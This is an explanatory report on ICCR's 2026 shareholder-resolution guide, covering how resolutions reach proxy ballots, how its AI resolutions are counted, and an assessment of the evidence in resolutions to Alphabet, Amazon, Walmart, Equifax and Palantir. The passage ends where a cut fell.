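# ICCR's Proxy Resolutions and Voting Guide and its technology and AI resolutions

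## What the guide is and how a resolution gets into it

The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR) is a US coalition of investors who use their shares in large companies to press those companies on social, environmental and governance questions. One of their main tools is the shareholder resolution, or shareholder proposal, a short written request that shareholders vote on at a company's annual meeting. Resolutions usually do not bind management. Most US companies hold these meetings in spring, which is called proxy season because most shareholders vote by proxy, returning a ballot in advance instead of attending. Before each season, ICCR publishes its *Proxy Resolutions and Voting Guide*, a collection of the resolutions its members have filed. The *2026 Proxy Resolutions and Voting Guide* (2026) contains 415 resolutions, ten of them on artificial intelligence by ICCR's count.

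### The coalition and its origins

ICCR has over 300 institutional investors as members and says they manage more than $4 trillion. More than half are faith-based, ICCR's chief executive, Josh Zinner, told Norton in an interview in *Faith-based Investors and Institutional Shareholders push back on ESG*. These include orders of Catholic sisters, Protestant denominations, a Jewish pension board and church-run hospital systems. The rest are mostly asset managers, labor unions, pension funds, foundations and campaign groups. Zinner also said that a religious investor's duty to its beneficiaries includes investing in line with the faith, so it can object to a company's conduct on openly moral grounds, while other members tie their objections to the company's long-term value. This difference explains a good deal about how the resolutions are written.

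The $4 trillion is the total that all ICCR members manage, not the amount behind any one resolution. Large commercial firms on ICCR's membership list, such as Schroders and Legal and General Investment Management, presumably account for much of it. A resolution from a congregation of sisters has the support of the congregation's own shares, the shares of any investors who join, and whatever votes they can win from other shareholders.

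ICCR traces itself to 1971, when the Episcopal Church asked General Motors to end its operations in apartheid South Africa. The church owned 12,574 of the company's 285.5 million shares, or about one in 23,000, Time reported. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, had historically kept nonfinancial resolutions out of companies' proxy materials. Paul Neuhauser, a law professor and an Episcopalian, won an exception for the church's request, according to The Living Church's *Neuhauser Honored for Half-Century of Responsible Investing*. The resolution received around 3 percent of the vote, according to Smith's *From South Africa to Climate Change*.

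ICCR's *For Five Decades, A Faithful Voice for Justice* describes the filers of 1971 as the coalition's "founding congregations". The organization took its present form in 1973. Columbia University Libraries' *Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility records, 1966-2011* describes a merger that year between a committee of church investors and the Corporate Information Center, a research project that had begun inside the National Council of Churches in 1971. The African Activist Archive's *Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility* also gives 1973 as the founding year.

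The first guide followed in 1974. According to ICCR (2026), the series aims to "educate and build support for member proposals". Members would want that support because a filer with one share in 23,000, as in the General Motors vote, depends almost entirely on persuading the other owners.

### From filing to print

The 2026 guide includes a resolution to Amazon titled "Alignment of AI Sales and Development with Responsible AI Approach". The American Baptist Home Mission Societies was the lead filer, the investor who submits the text and handles talks with the company. The nine co-filers were the asset manager NorthStar and eight Catholic orders or their investment trusts. ICCR members usually talk to a company before filing a resolution, and Zinner told Norton that they file "when dialogues are stuck".

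SEC Rule 14a-8 governs when a company must print a resolution filed by a shareholder in its proxy statement, the document it sends to shareholders before the meeting. The SEC's *Procedural Requirements and Resubmission Thresholds under Exchange Act Rule 14a-8* (2020) sets out who qualifies. An investor must have held at least $2,000 of the company's securities for three years, $15,000 for two, or $25,000 for one. These tests are stricter for small holders than the old one, which required $2,000 or 1 percent of the securities for one year. The SEC had not substantively changed that test since 1998. Investors may not pool their holdings to reach a threshold, so the American Baptists and each of their nine co-filers had to qualify alone. The filer must also offer the company specific times to meet, between 10 and 30 days after submitting the resolution.

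No one may submit more than one resolution for the same meeting, whether as a shareholder or as another shareholder's representative. An investor with several complaints about a company therefore has to choose among them, but a coalition can divide them among its members. The 2026 guide includes seven resolutions at Alphabet, Google's parent company, on subjects from executive pay to AI oversight, each led by a different member.

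The rule, as reprinted by the online law library Chan Robles, limits a resolution and its supporting statement to 500 words in total, so almost every resolution in the guide fits on a page. A typical one opens with "whereas" paragraphs that give the filer's reasons, then has a resolved clause, which states what shareholders are asking for. Filers word that clause as a request because, as ICCR's *2024 Proxy Resolutions and Voting Guide* (2024) explains, some states consider it improper for shareholders to give a board orders.

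Rule 14a-8 does not cover every resolution in the guide. The SEC exempts foreign private issuers, which include many companies based abroad, from the federal proxy rules. ICCR members also file resolutions at companies such as BP, Shell, Bank of Nova Scotia and the Canadian retailer Loblaw, where home-country law governs what goes on the ballot.

After a company receives a resolution, it can negotiate with the filers. If it agrees to their main requests, they may withdraw the resolution, which keeps it off the ballot. ICCR reported that just over 31 percent of its members' 2023 resolutions ended this way.

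A company that wants neither a deal nor a vote can try to leave the resolution out. Under the usual procedure, it sends the SEC's staff a no-action request, which asks them not to object to the omission and names the part of the rule it believes permits it. The filers answer, usually through a lawyer, and the staff take a side. By mid-February 2024, companies had challenged 42 of that season's resolutions. In 28 cases they cited "ordinary business", the exception for day-to-day management matters, and in 14 they argued that they had already substantially done what the filers wanted. ICCR's members had won over 82 percent of these disputes the year before. For the 2026 season, the SEC's staff largely stopped ruling on requests. That September, the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) proposed abolishing the rule altogether. In December McRitchie, in *Lobby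 Day* (2026), was still urging Congress to oppose the plan.

If neither route removes the resolution, it goes to a vote, and one of the filers or a stand-in must present it at the meeting. Majorities are so rare that ICCR calls any vote above 25 percent very successful. A company may refuse a resolution on substantially the same subject as one from the past five years if the most recent vote was within the past three years and support was too low. The minimum is 5 percent after one vote, 15 percent after two and 25 percent after three or more.

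ICCR closes its list before most of this has happened. The cutoff was the end of January for the 2018 and 2019 editions, between 15 and 21 February for those from 2020 to 2024, and 20 February for 2026. The 2026 guide came out a month later, and its introduction refers to news from early March, so the text is slightly newer than the count of resolutions. ICCR expected filings to keep growing for another two months and promised to publish final outcomes that summer in its season recap, *Catalyzing Corporate Change*.

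### Reading the 2026 edition

The 2026 guide has 200 pages in four parts. The executive summary gives totals, trends and a timeline of recent political and legal threats to shareholder resolutions. The second part lists the resolutions by company, with a status and page number for each. The third part fills most of the guide and contains the full texts, grouped under seven topics. The last part is an index of every filer, with an asterisk marking lead filers. The Amazon resolution, for example, is listed as "Challenged" and appears on page 157 among the human rights resolutions, but only the index shows who filed it.

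The most common status label, "Filed", means only that ICCR had recorded nothing further by the time it closed the list. Some of these resolutions were on their way to a ballot and others were under negotiation, but ICCR chooses not to identify those under negotiation. "Challenged" used to mean that the company had gone to the SEC; in 2026 it means that the company has told the filer it intends to leave the resolution out. "Agreement" marks a resolution that the filers dropped because the company met its main requests, and "Withdrawn" marks one they dropped with no agreement noted in the list. "Vote" means that a resolution has reached shareholders, and it appears only once, for a packaging resolution at Procter & Gamble. Two entries don't use these labels. One at Tyson Foods reads "On Proxy", meaning that the company has printed it, and one at the software company Zscaler already gives its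 result, 51.2 percent.

The counts in the list and the summary do not quite agree. ICCR reports in the summary that companies intend to exclude 84 resolutions, but the list has 70 marked "Challenged". The summary also has 33 agreements, which matches the list only if the four "Withdrawn" entries are added to its 29 agreements. ICCR's statement that 71 percent of resolutions "appear to be heading to a vote" seems to be based on the summary's figures, since subtracting 84 and 33 from 415 leaves 298, or about 72 percent. The 71 percent is an upper estimate because it includes every resolution still in private talks in February, some of which would later end in agreements.

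### What the total measures

Of the 415 resolutions, 255 concern corporate governance, meaning the rules by which shareholders, directors and executives share power. ICCR says in a footnote that one member, Chevedden Corporate Governance, filed most of these. John Chevedden, an individual investor, files under that name. He filed about 236 of the 255, by a count of the index, and is also the lead filer of 19 of the 30 resolutions on political spending. Many of his resolutions are the same text sent to different companies. For example, the list refers readers to the same page for about 70 companies that received a resolution to separate the jobs of chair and chief executive.

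Set beside the 2024 edition, the effect on the total is plain.

| Topic | 2024 guide | 2026 guide |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate governance | 41 | 255 |
| Human and worker rights | 75 | 34 |
| Climate change | 70 | 33 |
| Environmental health | 31 | 33 |
| Lobbying and political spending | 63 | 30 |
| Health equity | 17 | 16 |
| Diversity | 46 | 14 |
| Total as ICCR gives it | 344 | 415 |

(The 2024 topics add up to 343, one short of ICCR's total.)

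The total rose by about a fifth in two years, but without governance resolutions it fell from roughly 300 to 160. Resolutions on human and worker rights, the section that holds most of the AI resolutions, fell by more than half. Using the total to measure investors' attention to social issues would therefore get the direction of change wrong. Governance matters to those issues because voting rules determine how much pressure shareholders can apply on anything else, but a request for a separate board chair at an auto-parts maker is little evidence of how much investors care about privacy or wages.

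Even within a single topic, very different efforts count equally. Eighteen investors put their names to a resolution on customers' data privacy at Home Depot, and it counts once, as does each of Chevedden's standard texts.

### What ICCR disclaims

At the front of the 2026 guide, ICCR states that it is not giving investment, financial planning, legal, accounting or tax advice, and that nobody should base an investment or a vote on the guide alone. It adds that the guide is not a solicitation, in the narrow legal sense of asking shareholders to hand over their votes, and that ICCR cannot accept anyone's proxy card. ICCR does want shareholders to support the resolutions, and in the 2024 edition it invited investors to vote "in favor of those that you can".

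A Texas law of June 2025, Senate Bill 2337, restricts advice on proxy voting that draws on environmental, social or diversity considerations, which raises the question of how the state would class publications like the guide. Zinner told Norton that the law's definition of a proxy adviser could cover many organizations that work on shareholder advocacy, and that the law would make them announce that their advice does not serve shareholders' financial interest alone. ICCR, United Church Funds and the sustainable-investment group Ceres sued in November 2025 to stop Texas from enforcing it.

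ICCR also does not endorse or validate the sources cited in the guide. The filers write the resolutions and supply the footnotes, so a figure in a "whereas" paragraph is the filer's claim, and readers should check the source before relying on it. In a 2026 resolution on human rights in PepsiCo's supply chains, two of the ten footnotes still carry the tag that ChatGPT adds to its links.

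## How the guide has classified and counted technology and AI resolutions

ICCR classifies and counts the resolutions itself. It labeled ten resolutions for 2026 as AI, but a reader who applies a different rule to the same guide can count eight, eleven or twenty. Comparing years is even harder because some of what filers now call AI used to have other names.

### From facial recognition to AI

From about 2018 to 2023, ICCR members' technology resolutions mostly concerned particular products and practices, such as facial recognition software, how social networks decide which posts to remove, advertising that relies on personal data, and the algorithms that rank what users see. Many of these systems rely on machine learning, the technique behind most current AI, but filers treated them as questions of surveillance, speech or privacy.

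By 2024 AI had become a separate subject in the guide. ICCR counted eleven AI resolutions that year and took them as a sign of "sharply growing investor concern". Its list of new resolutions that season included three on AI. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US labor unions, was the lead filer of two, which asked for an "AI Transparency Report" and a board committee on AI risks. The investment firm Arjuna Capital led the third, on false information from generative AI (software that produces text, images or video on request). ICCR's stated concerns included layoffs, the exposure of private data, bias in health care and, in a presidential election year, election falsehoods.

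The transparency request mattered beyond ICCR's membership. Groves and Lawton (2024), of the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a UN-supported investor network, described 2024 as the first year in which filers asked companies to report on ethical considerations around AI. *Unveiling Key Trends in AI Shareholder Proposals*, a Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance review of AI resolutions at US companies, found that the number of resolutions grew that year mainly because of requests for transparency about AI use and ethical guidelines.

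Resolutions on older subjects continued, sometimes with "AI" added to the title. A 2024 resolution at Alphabet, "Human Rights Impact of AI Driven Ad Practices", continues earlier requests about targeted advertising. The 2026 AI resolutions also cover older subjects. Amazon's includes a complaint about facial recognition in its Ring doorbell cameras, and one of Meta's is about using people's chatbot conversations to choose which advertisements they see. Part of the growth in AI resolutions therefore comes from relabeling older subjects, and a search for "AI" in older editions would miss the earlier resolutions most like these.

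The next edition, published in March 2025 (ICCR, 2025), added requests for data-protection assessments and for reports on data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services. Filers wanted to know how technology companies would keep their climate promises while building so many data centers. In the 2026 guide ICCR calls the data-center request new, but the text sent to Amazon seems to have been written about a year earlier. Its most recent dated source is from November 2024, and in it the filers ask whether Amazon can maintain a renewable-energy record from 2023.

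By 2026 the title "AI Transparency Report" had disappeared from ICCR's list of human rights topics. Amazon, Salesforce and Walmart had all published principles for responsible AI by then, and filers were asking how the companies put them into practice. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta still received AI resolutions, but filers now also targeted the pharmacy and insurance company CVS Health, the credit bureau Equifax and Walmart, which mainly use AI in businesses other than technology. In 2024, members had already asked the insurer UnitedHealth to explain how it uses AI, noting that predictive algorithms had been used to deny patients care.

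### The 2026 issue tags

ICCR arranged the human rights section of the 2026 guide by theme and printed one or two tags, such as "AI" or "Immigration", on each page. In the executive summary it gives totals under the heading "Tech & Human Rights Filings":

| Issue | Resolutions |
|---|---|
| Surveillance / data privacy | 11 |
| AI | 10 |
| Immigration | 9 |
| Conflict-affected and high-risk areas | 6 |
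| Impact on children | 3 |
| Hate speech | 1 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 1 |

These figures add up to 41, although the human rights section has only 34 resolutions, nine of which have none of these tags. The main reason is that some resolutions have more than one tag. Amazon's AI resolution, for example, also has the immigration tag because it discusses the company's cloud services for US immigration authorities, so adding the rows together counts it twice.

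Overlap explains only part of the difference. The printed pages have 33 of these tags, eight fewer than the table, spread over 25 resolutions, eight of which have two tags each. The pages match the table on AI, immigration, conflict areas and hate speech, but "Data Privacy" appears on six pages rather than eleven, "Children" on one rather than three, and misinformation on none rather than one.

The most likely explanation is that ICCR used broader categories for the table than for the pages. The first row covers surveillance as well as privacy, so it could include a resolution about the data-analysis company Palantir, whose software helps US authorities track migrants. It could also include an untagged resolution in the health equity section, on health data at the Canadian retailer Loblaw. The single misinformation filing is presumably the Alphabet resolution on generative AI, which is tagged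 only "AI". These are guesses, because ICCR does not list the resolutions counted in each row.

The table's heading is also misleading about its subject. The six conflict resolutions include one on GE Aerospace's military engines, one on the manufacturer Eaton's weapons-related products, and one on PepsiCo's business in Russia. The immigration tag covers a resolution on Tyson Foods' meatpacking workforce and another on the prison company GEO Group's part in deportation flights. Eleven of the 25 tagged resolutions went to companies outside the technology sector. A few of those are still about technology, such as the ones on license-plate cameras at Home Depot and Lowe's. But the table works better as a list of human rights themes than as a count of technology filings.

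### Recounting the AI resolutions

One of the ten resolutions in the AI row makes no request about AI, although the row looks like the most reliable one because its resolutions sit together on pages 156 to 165. The filers request a report on how US immigration policy affects Alphabet's operations, and they mention AI because the company depends on foreign-born researchers. They note that six of the eight researchers who wrote the Google paper behind today's generative AI were born outside the United States. An investor counting resolutions that press Alphabet on how it builds or uses AI would leave this one out.

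The guide also leaves the AI tag off some resolutions about AI. Salesforce, which sells business software, received two. The one on whether its AI complies with its human rights commitments has the AI tag, but the one requesting a yearly summary of its "dual-use and military AI projects" is tagged only for conflict areas. Palantir also received two resolutions, both of which concern what customers do with its software and describe AI systems at length. The one mainly about domestic surveillance and immigration has the AI tag, but the one about military and security customers does not.

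The layout may explain this. ICCR placed immigration first in the section, followed by AI, privacy and conflict, and most of the resolutions with two tags are at the boundary between two themes. Resolutions on military technology went into the conflict group and got no second tag. The climate and environment pages on data centers have no tags at all, so a resolution there could not be tagged as AI, whatever its content.

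In its executive summary, ICCR describes the season's AI resolutions more broadly than in its table. It includes weapons, data centers' energy demand and "AI-driven water risk", and says that the last two are in other sections. The following list has the ten tagged resolutions and ten untagged ones in which AI is part of the filers' argument. The last column shows whether the resolved clause mentions AI.

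| Page | Company | Subject | AI tag | AI in resolved clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | Amazon | Climate commitments and data centers | No | Yes |
| 23 | Alphabet | Climate commitments and data centers | No | Yes |
| 24 | Meta | Climate commitments and data centers | No | Yes |
| 25 | NVIDIA | Emissions from the use of its products | No | No |
| 26 | Dominion Energy | Cost of serving data centers that may never open | No | No |
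| 27 | Southern Company | Who pays for data centers' power supply | No | No |
| 122 | Digital Realty | Water risk at data centers | No | No |
| 156 | Alphabet | Effects of immigration policy | Yes | No |
| 157 | Amazon | Whether AI sales match its principles | Yes | Yes |
| 158 | Palantir | Human rights impact of its products | Yes | No |
| 159 | Walmart | Effects of AI and automation on workers | Yes | Yes |
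| 160 | Salesforce | AI and human rights commitments | Yes | Yes |
| 161 | Alphabet | Board oversight of AI | Yes | Yes |
| 162 | Alphabet | False information from generative AI | Yes | No |
| 163 | Equifax | AI agents | Yes | Yes |
| 164 | CVS Health | Cybersecurity risks from AI | Yes | Yes |
| 165 | Meta | Data from chatbot conversations | Yes | Yes |
| 167 | Salesforce | Military AI projects | No | Yes |
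| 168 | NVIDIA | Reasons for military sales | No | No |
| 169 | Palantir | Defense customers in conflict areas | No | No |

Four rules applied to this list give four totals:

| Rule | Resolutions |
|---|---|
| Narrow: the resolved clause asks about the company's development, sale, use or oversight of AI | 8 |
| ICCR's AI tag | 10 |
| The resolved clause mentions AI | 11 |
| Broad: AI is part of the filers' argument | At least 20 |

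The count rises from eight to eleven if it includes the three data-center resolutions at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Their resolved clauses mention AI only as a source of electricity demand, and a company could satisfy them by buying more clean power without changing its AI.

Anyone can repeat a count based on the resolved clause. *Proxy Preview*, an annual survey of environmental and social resolutions, uses roughly this method, classifying resolutions by what the resolved clause requests and sometimes considering the rest of the text, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Environmental & Social Policy Issues in the 2024 U.S. Proxy Season* (2024). Considering the rest of the text is necessary because a count based only on the clause would exclude one of the clearest AI resolutions in the guide. Alphabet's resolution on generative AI asks the company to limit "false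 information on the platform" without mentioning AI in the clause, though the title and nearly every paragraph are about it.

ICCR's total of ten is a reasonable estimate, but partly by luck, because removing the Alphabet immigration resolution and adding the Salesforce military one leaves it unchanged. Treating both Palantir resolutions alike would then raise it to eleven. The broad figure of twenty instead measures how often AI now comes up when investors raise other concerns, such as household electricity bills in Georgia.

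### Comparing 2024 with 2026

ICCR counted eleven AI resolutions in 2024 and ten in 2026, but the two counts may not be comparable. The 2024 count seems to include resolutions from more than one section of the guide, since ICCR mentions health care bias as one of the subjects covered and discusses the UnitedHealth resolution under health equity. The ten from 2026 all come from the human rights section.

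AI's share of resolutions also depends on the denominator. AI resolutions made up about 3 percent of the 2024 guide and about 2 percent of the 2026 guide. Excluding governance resolutions, which swelled the 2026 total, AI's share rose from under 4 percent to just over 6 percent. This second measure is a better indication of ICCR members' priorities, but much of the rise came from a drop in resolutions on other social and environmental subjects, as the number of AI resolutions fell slightly.

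Both counts are also early. The guide listed 344 resolutions for the 2024 season, and ICCR's later recap put the total at nearly 400. Some of the additional filings may have been about AI, and both counts are so small that two or three late filings would be enough to reverse the trend.

### Counts of the whole market

Other organizations count AI resolutions from all shareholders, not only ICCR's members. The PRI counted 8 in 2023, 12 in 2024 and 23 in 2025, nearly doubling in the last of those years. Another series shows a decline, from 13 in 2024 to 11 in 2025.

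One possible reason is that withdrawn and excluded resolutions count as filed but never reach a vote. When ICCR closed its 2026 list, Equifax had already reached an agreement on its AI resolution, and Amazon and Palantir had said they intended to exclude theirs. At most seven of the ten tagged resolutions could then reach a ballot if both exclusions succeeded, or eight if only one did. The number of votes can therefore fall even as filings rise, if companies settle or exclude more resolutions that year.

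That could explain the two figures for 2025, if shareholders filed 23 resolutions and 11 went to a vote, but not those for 2024, because 13 resolutions can't reach a vote if shareholders filed only 12. The two series must also differ in what they count as AI, which companies they cover, or when their year begins and ends.

One possible reason the counts differ is that they cover different countries. Groves and Lawton count resolutions about nature across the United States and Canada, which suggests that the PRI's database extends beyond US companies. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance review, which covers only US companies, found 23 AI resolutions between January 2023 and the end of June 2024. That figure is unrelated to the PRI's 23 for 2025. The review also reports that the number doubled in 2024, which implies about 8 in 2023 and 15 in the first half of 2024.

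The year a resolution is counted in can depend on how the count defines a year. Microsoft holds its annual meeting in December, so a resolution there may fall in one calendar year but in the next year's proxy season. A count that stops in June will miss the autumn meetings.

Growth rates vary more between sources than the counts do. From 2023 to 2024, AI resolutions rose by half in the PRI's figures and doubled in the Harvard Forum review. The filers of the 2026 Salesforce resolution, citing a different article from the same forum, say AI resolutions "more than quadrupled". All three could be accurate under their own definitions. But when the starting number is about eight, a single investor who files the same text at half a dozen companies can produce most of the increase, so a percentage without the list of resolutions behind it is weak evidence of a trend.

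### Companies outside the guide

ICCR members can file resolutions only at companies with public shareholders. When the 2026 edition came out, that excluded OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers. In that edition, ICCR cites news reports that the US military used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in its attack on Iran, and calls AI's growing use in war "cause for grave concern".

Shareholders could approach privately held AI companies indirectly, through the listed companies that invest in them. In the resolution on Salesforce's military AI, shareholders object to the company's stakes in AI firms with defense contracts, and a footnote links to its venture arm's page on an Anthropic funding round. The resolution on NVIDIA's military sales makes a similar point about that company's investments. Having public shareholders doesn't guarantee that a company is covered. Microsoft has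 millions of them and is one of the largest sellers of AI services, but it is not in the 2026 list of companies.

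## How the guide makes the case for an AI resolution

In the executive summary of the 2026 guide, ICCR blames the harm that technology companies do on business models that depend mainly on targeted advertising and on "a lack of accountability" for how companies develop and use AI. The harms it lists include misinformation, hate speech, illegal surveillance and discrimination. It adds that other industries are now rushing to adopt AI, which puts privacy and jobs at risk. ICCR leaves the evidence for these claims to the resolutions.

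Only one of the ten AI resolutions, filed at Meta, is about advertising. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would start using people's conversations with its chatbots to choose the ads and posts they see. The filers want Meta's board to oversee and publish a data protection assessment that covers how users can opt out. They also say users can't fully opt out, so a candid report might mostly confirm their complaint. ICCR's point about accountability fits the other resolutions better. Equifax, Palantir and Walmart don't make most of their money from advertising, but they all use or sell AI that affects people who can't see how it works.

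### The parts of a resolution

Everything in a resolution apart from the resolved clause is there to support it. Five of the ten AI resolutions open with that clause, and the other five place it later. Nine have between 9 and 15 footnotes, while Alphabet's resolution on board oversight has none. The guide's printed tags are less specific than those in the online database, where ICCR (2026) labels one Alphabet resolution with "Algorithmic Harm" and "Misinformation/Disinformation" as well as AI.

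Eight of the ten resolutions ask the company to publish a report or assessment. The other two, at Alphabet and CVS, ask for a change to a board committee's charter, which sets out the committee's duties. None of the ten asks a company to withdraw or delay a product or to turn away a customer.

Seven of the eight requests for reports call for a reasonable cost and let the company leave out proprietary information. These conditions answer two predictable objections, but they also give the company a lot of control over what it reveals. Many filers leave further details to the board's discretion, presumably because a company can more easily exclude a resolution that tries to manage its ordinary business.

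The arguments also follow a pattern. A company uses AI in a way that may harm people, and the harm could cost shareholders money through lawsuits, fines or lost customers, so shareholders need more information or better oversight. The financial argument lets a congregation with a moral objection seek votes from investors who care only about returns. Filers outside ICCR use the same pattern. In Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, requests a yearly report on improper use of data in AI and warns of much the same costs.

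### Oversight of AI at Alphabet

In the Alphabet resolution on board oversight, shareholders ask the board to add AI to the charter of its Audit Committee, the directors who supervise the company's accounts and financial risks. With this small change in wording, the committee would formally oversee the "responsible development and deployment" of AI, including risks to the human rights of users and others, and would discuss significant matters with the full board. The Shareholder Association for Research and Education (SHARE), a Canadian nonprofit that works with institutional investors, filed the resolution for the United Church of Canada's pension plan. The guide names only SHARE, but the US fund manager Parnassus Investments and the Danish pension company PFA joined the filing, according to SHARE (2026).

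Alphabet prompted the resolution by reorganizing its committees in October 2025. The Audit Committee's charter had included oversight of civil and human rights since 2020, but the new version left it out. The filers say that Alphabet removed the same duty from the charter of its Risk and Compliance Committee. But Alphabet only created that committee that month, so it seems to have had no earlier charter.

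SHARE's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026), a longer letter asking other shareholders to support the resolution, explains the reason for the reorganization. Shareholders had filed a derivative lawsuit, a suit on the company's behalf, accusing the board of allowing anticompetitive conduct in search, advertising and the Google Play app store. To settle, Alphabet agreed to spend $500 million over ten years and revise its compliance structure.

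The lawsuit is the resolution's only example of poor oversight costing shareholders money. The filers write that the settlement illustrates the danger of "unaddressed vulnerabilities in AI governance systems". But the case was about antitrust, so it supports the general point that weak oversight can be expensive without being evidence about AI.

SHARE gives better examples in the letter. Google agreed in 2026 to pay $68 million to settle claims that its voice assistant secretly listened to private conversations. It also settled lawsuits alleging that chatbots from Character.AI, a company whose technology it licenses, harmed minors. But $68 million is less than 0.1 percent of the $91.4 billion that Alphabet spent on capital projects in 2025. Shareholders have little financial reason to act over costs of that size, however serious the harm to the people involved.

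The filers also compare Alphabet with Microsoft, eBay, Cisco and Comcast, which have each assigned AI to at least one board committee. SHARE adds research by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on voting, which found that 63 percent of S&P 100 companies had given AI oversight to a specific committee. These comparisons are a good argument for assigning AI to a committee, but a weaker one for choosing Alphabet's Audit Committee. Microsoft uses a committee on environmental, social and public policy, and Meta uses one on privacy and product compliance. Alphabet's new Risk and Compliance Committee has taken over legal, policy and reputational risks, leaving the Audit Committee with mainly financial and operational ones. SHARE's letter argues more generally for AI oversight in "relevant committee charters", and this wording suits the new structure better than the resolution's does.

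Alphabet's board recommended voting against the resolution. In its reply, Alphabet says that the full board already oversees AI strategy and risk with help from three committees, and that broad charters allow those committees to be "nimble and flexible". SHARE answers that Alphabet had not explained this division of work since the reorganization, and that a reply to a resolution does not replace a written duty. SHARE's objection seems fair, because Alphabet says the Risk and Compliance Committee handles AI risks "as needed", which leaves open how often it does so.

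Alphabet's reply also omits a 2025 change to its AI principles, which were first published in 2018 and which the company presents as a continuing guide. Google dropped a commitment that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. SHARE raises this in its letter and questions whether the board knew. The resolution doesn't mention it, though the change is a much better example than the antitrust case of why board oversight of AI might matter.

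A charter change might not have prevented that decision, because a committee can review a risk every quarter and still accept it. But it would give particular directors a duty to review such changes, and shareholders could vote against those directors if they neglected that duty.

Investors disagree about how much a written duty adds. In a Glass Lewis survey that SHARE cites, almost half of US investors wanted companies to put AI oversight in a charter or similar document. The Italian asset manager Anima supported a comparable resolution, which asked for an independent assessment of how AI-driven advertising affects human rights. In a PRI database of voting intentions, Anima said the resolution would help shareholders "better understand and evaluate" the company's oversight. An investor can accept this reasoning without believing that the company has done anything wrong, but it also implies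 that an investor who finds the company's existing reports sufficient should vote no.

### Arguments at other companies

In the Amazon resolution, the filers argue that the company's sales contradict its own principles. Amazon has eight priorities for responsible AI, including fairness, privacy and safety. The filers contrast these with its work for US immigration authorities, facial recognition in its Ring doorbells, and Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with Israel. They cite one investigation that found Israel had stored surveillance data on Amazon's servers and sometimes used it in airstrikes, and another that found the contract bars Amazon from suspending service even if Israel breaks its terms. They describe Nimbus as Amazon's $1.2 billion contract but don't mention that Amazon shares it with Google.

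The strength of this argument depends on what the principles cover. As the filers describe them, the principles mostly concern how an AI system works, such as whether it treats different groups fairly. Amazon could reply that a fair and secure system meets the principles no matter who buys it. The filers' best answer is the safety principle, which includes preventing misuse. They request a report on whether Amazon's sales match the principles, but Amazon would be judging itself, and the board could decide whether to list any mismatches. The report would be most useful if Amazon explained whether it can cut off a government that misuses its services.

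The asset manager NorthStar makes a similar argument about Salesforce, with less evidence. It says that "recent developments" raise doubts about whether the company follows its AI principles, but doesn't name any product or customer that violates them. Its main complaint is that Salesforce publishes no audits or impact assessments.

The other main AI resolution at Alphabet starts from harm that has already happened. Vancity Investment Management, a Canadian firm, wants an outside assessment of what more Alphabet could do about falsehoods from its generative AI. The resolution cites a finding by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of information, that Google's Gemini chatbot spread false claims nearly 17 percent of the time. Vancity doesn't mention that the headline of NewsGuard's report gives a figure of 35 percent for AI models in general, about twice Gemini's rate.

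Vancity also says that a Google image generator advanced false claims in 100 percent of NewsGuard's tests, but the testers had asked it to. A tool that makes fakes on request needs different remedies from a chatbot that misinforms someone who wants the truth. Vancity's list of lawsuits over AI falsehoods also wrongly includes one in Washington. Penske Media, the owner of Rolling Stone, brought that suit because Google's AI summaries used its journalism and drew readers away from its sites.

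In its reply, Alphabet describes its precautions at length. One of its teams ran more than 350 exercises in 2025 to provoke bad outputs, and the company adds invisible watermarks to AI-generated content. It concedes that language models "occasionally produce incorrect or inaccurate outputs", but it gives no error rate and doesn't respond to NewsGuard's figures or the lawsuits. An outside assessment could measure how often the models are wrong, but the resolved clause requires it only to identify further steps Alphabet could take.

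The Equifax resolution is about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without a person approving each step. Equifax uses more than two dozen, according to the filers, the Nathan Cummings Foundation and Open MIC, a nonprofit that works with shareholders on technology. They cite the company's Australian website. The credit bureau's records can include people's health information and location. The filers cite no harm by any of these agents, but point to earlier failures, such as a 2017 data breach that exposed 143 million Americans' information and cost up to $700 million. In 2022, Equifax also sent lenders wrong credit scores for three weeks. These cases show how expensive a mistake at Equifax can be, but not whether agents make one more likely. A report suits this concern fairly well, since the filers mainly want to know what controls exist, which Equifax could disclose.

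The labor group United for Respect and a Catholic congregation ask Walmart how it addresses and measures AI's effects on its workers. Their best example is a system from October 2025 that uses an algorithm to set hourly employees' annual raises by performance, replacing an approach based on length of service. Their request is weaker than their complaint. In the resolved clause, they ask for a report on "principles", which Walmart could provide without saying how many jobs had changed or disappeared.

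United for Respect Education Fund's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-103* (2026), another letter to shareholders, is clearer about what the group wants. It notes that Walmart doesn't publish job counts before and after automation, injury rates at more and less automated sites, or the results of retraining. It also includes a survey in which 54 percent of Walmart workers reported staff reductions at their workplace after new technology arrived. The group campaigns for retail workers, so its respondents may not be typical of Walmart's 2.1 million employees, which is a good reason to want the company's own numbers.

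Walmart's board called the extra report unnecessary, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Shareholders Reject Bid to Require AI Workplace Impact Report*. United for Respect Education Fund says the board pointed to its existing oversight, including technology executives on key committees. Investors can learn from this who is responsible for AI at Walmart, but not what those people measure.

The Palantir resolution asks the company to publish a human rights impact assessment, a study of whom its products could harm, how badly, and how the company should respond. Palantir says it follows the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary standard under which companies should look for such harm. The filers object that Palantir doesn't disclose whether it carries out these assessments, though this doesn't prove that it carries out none. They describe software that combines social media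 with other private data to find migrants for deportation, and programs that help police predict crime.

This request addresses the filers' concern more directly than the others because it covers both policies and actual effects on people. But Palantir could do the assessment itself and leave out proprietary information, which might include much of its government work. The Presbyterian Church (USA), which leads the resolution on Palantir's defense customers, asks for an independent third party instead.

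### Errors in the evidence

The error about the antitrust case at Alphabet is the most damaging one in the AI resolutions because the case is the filers' only example of the cost they warn about, though other errors are easier to notice.

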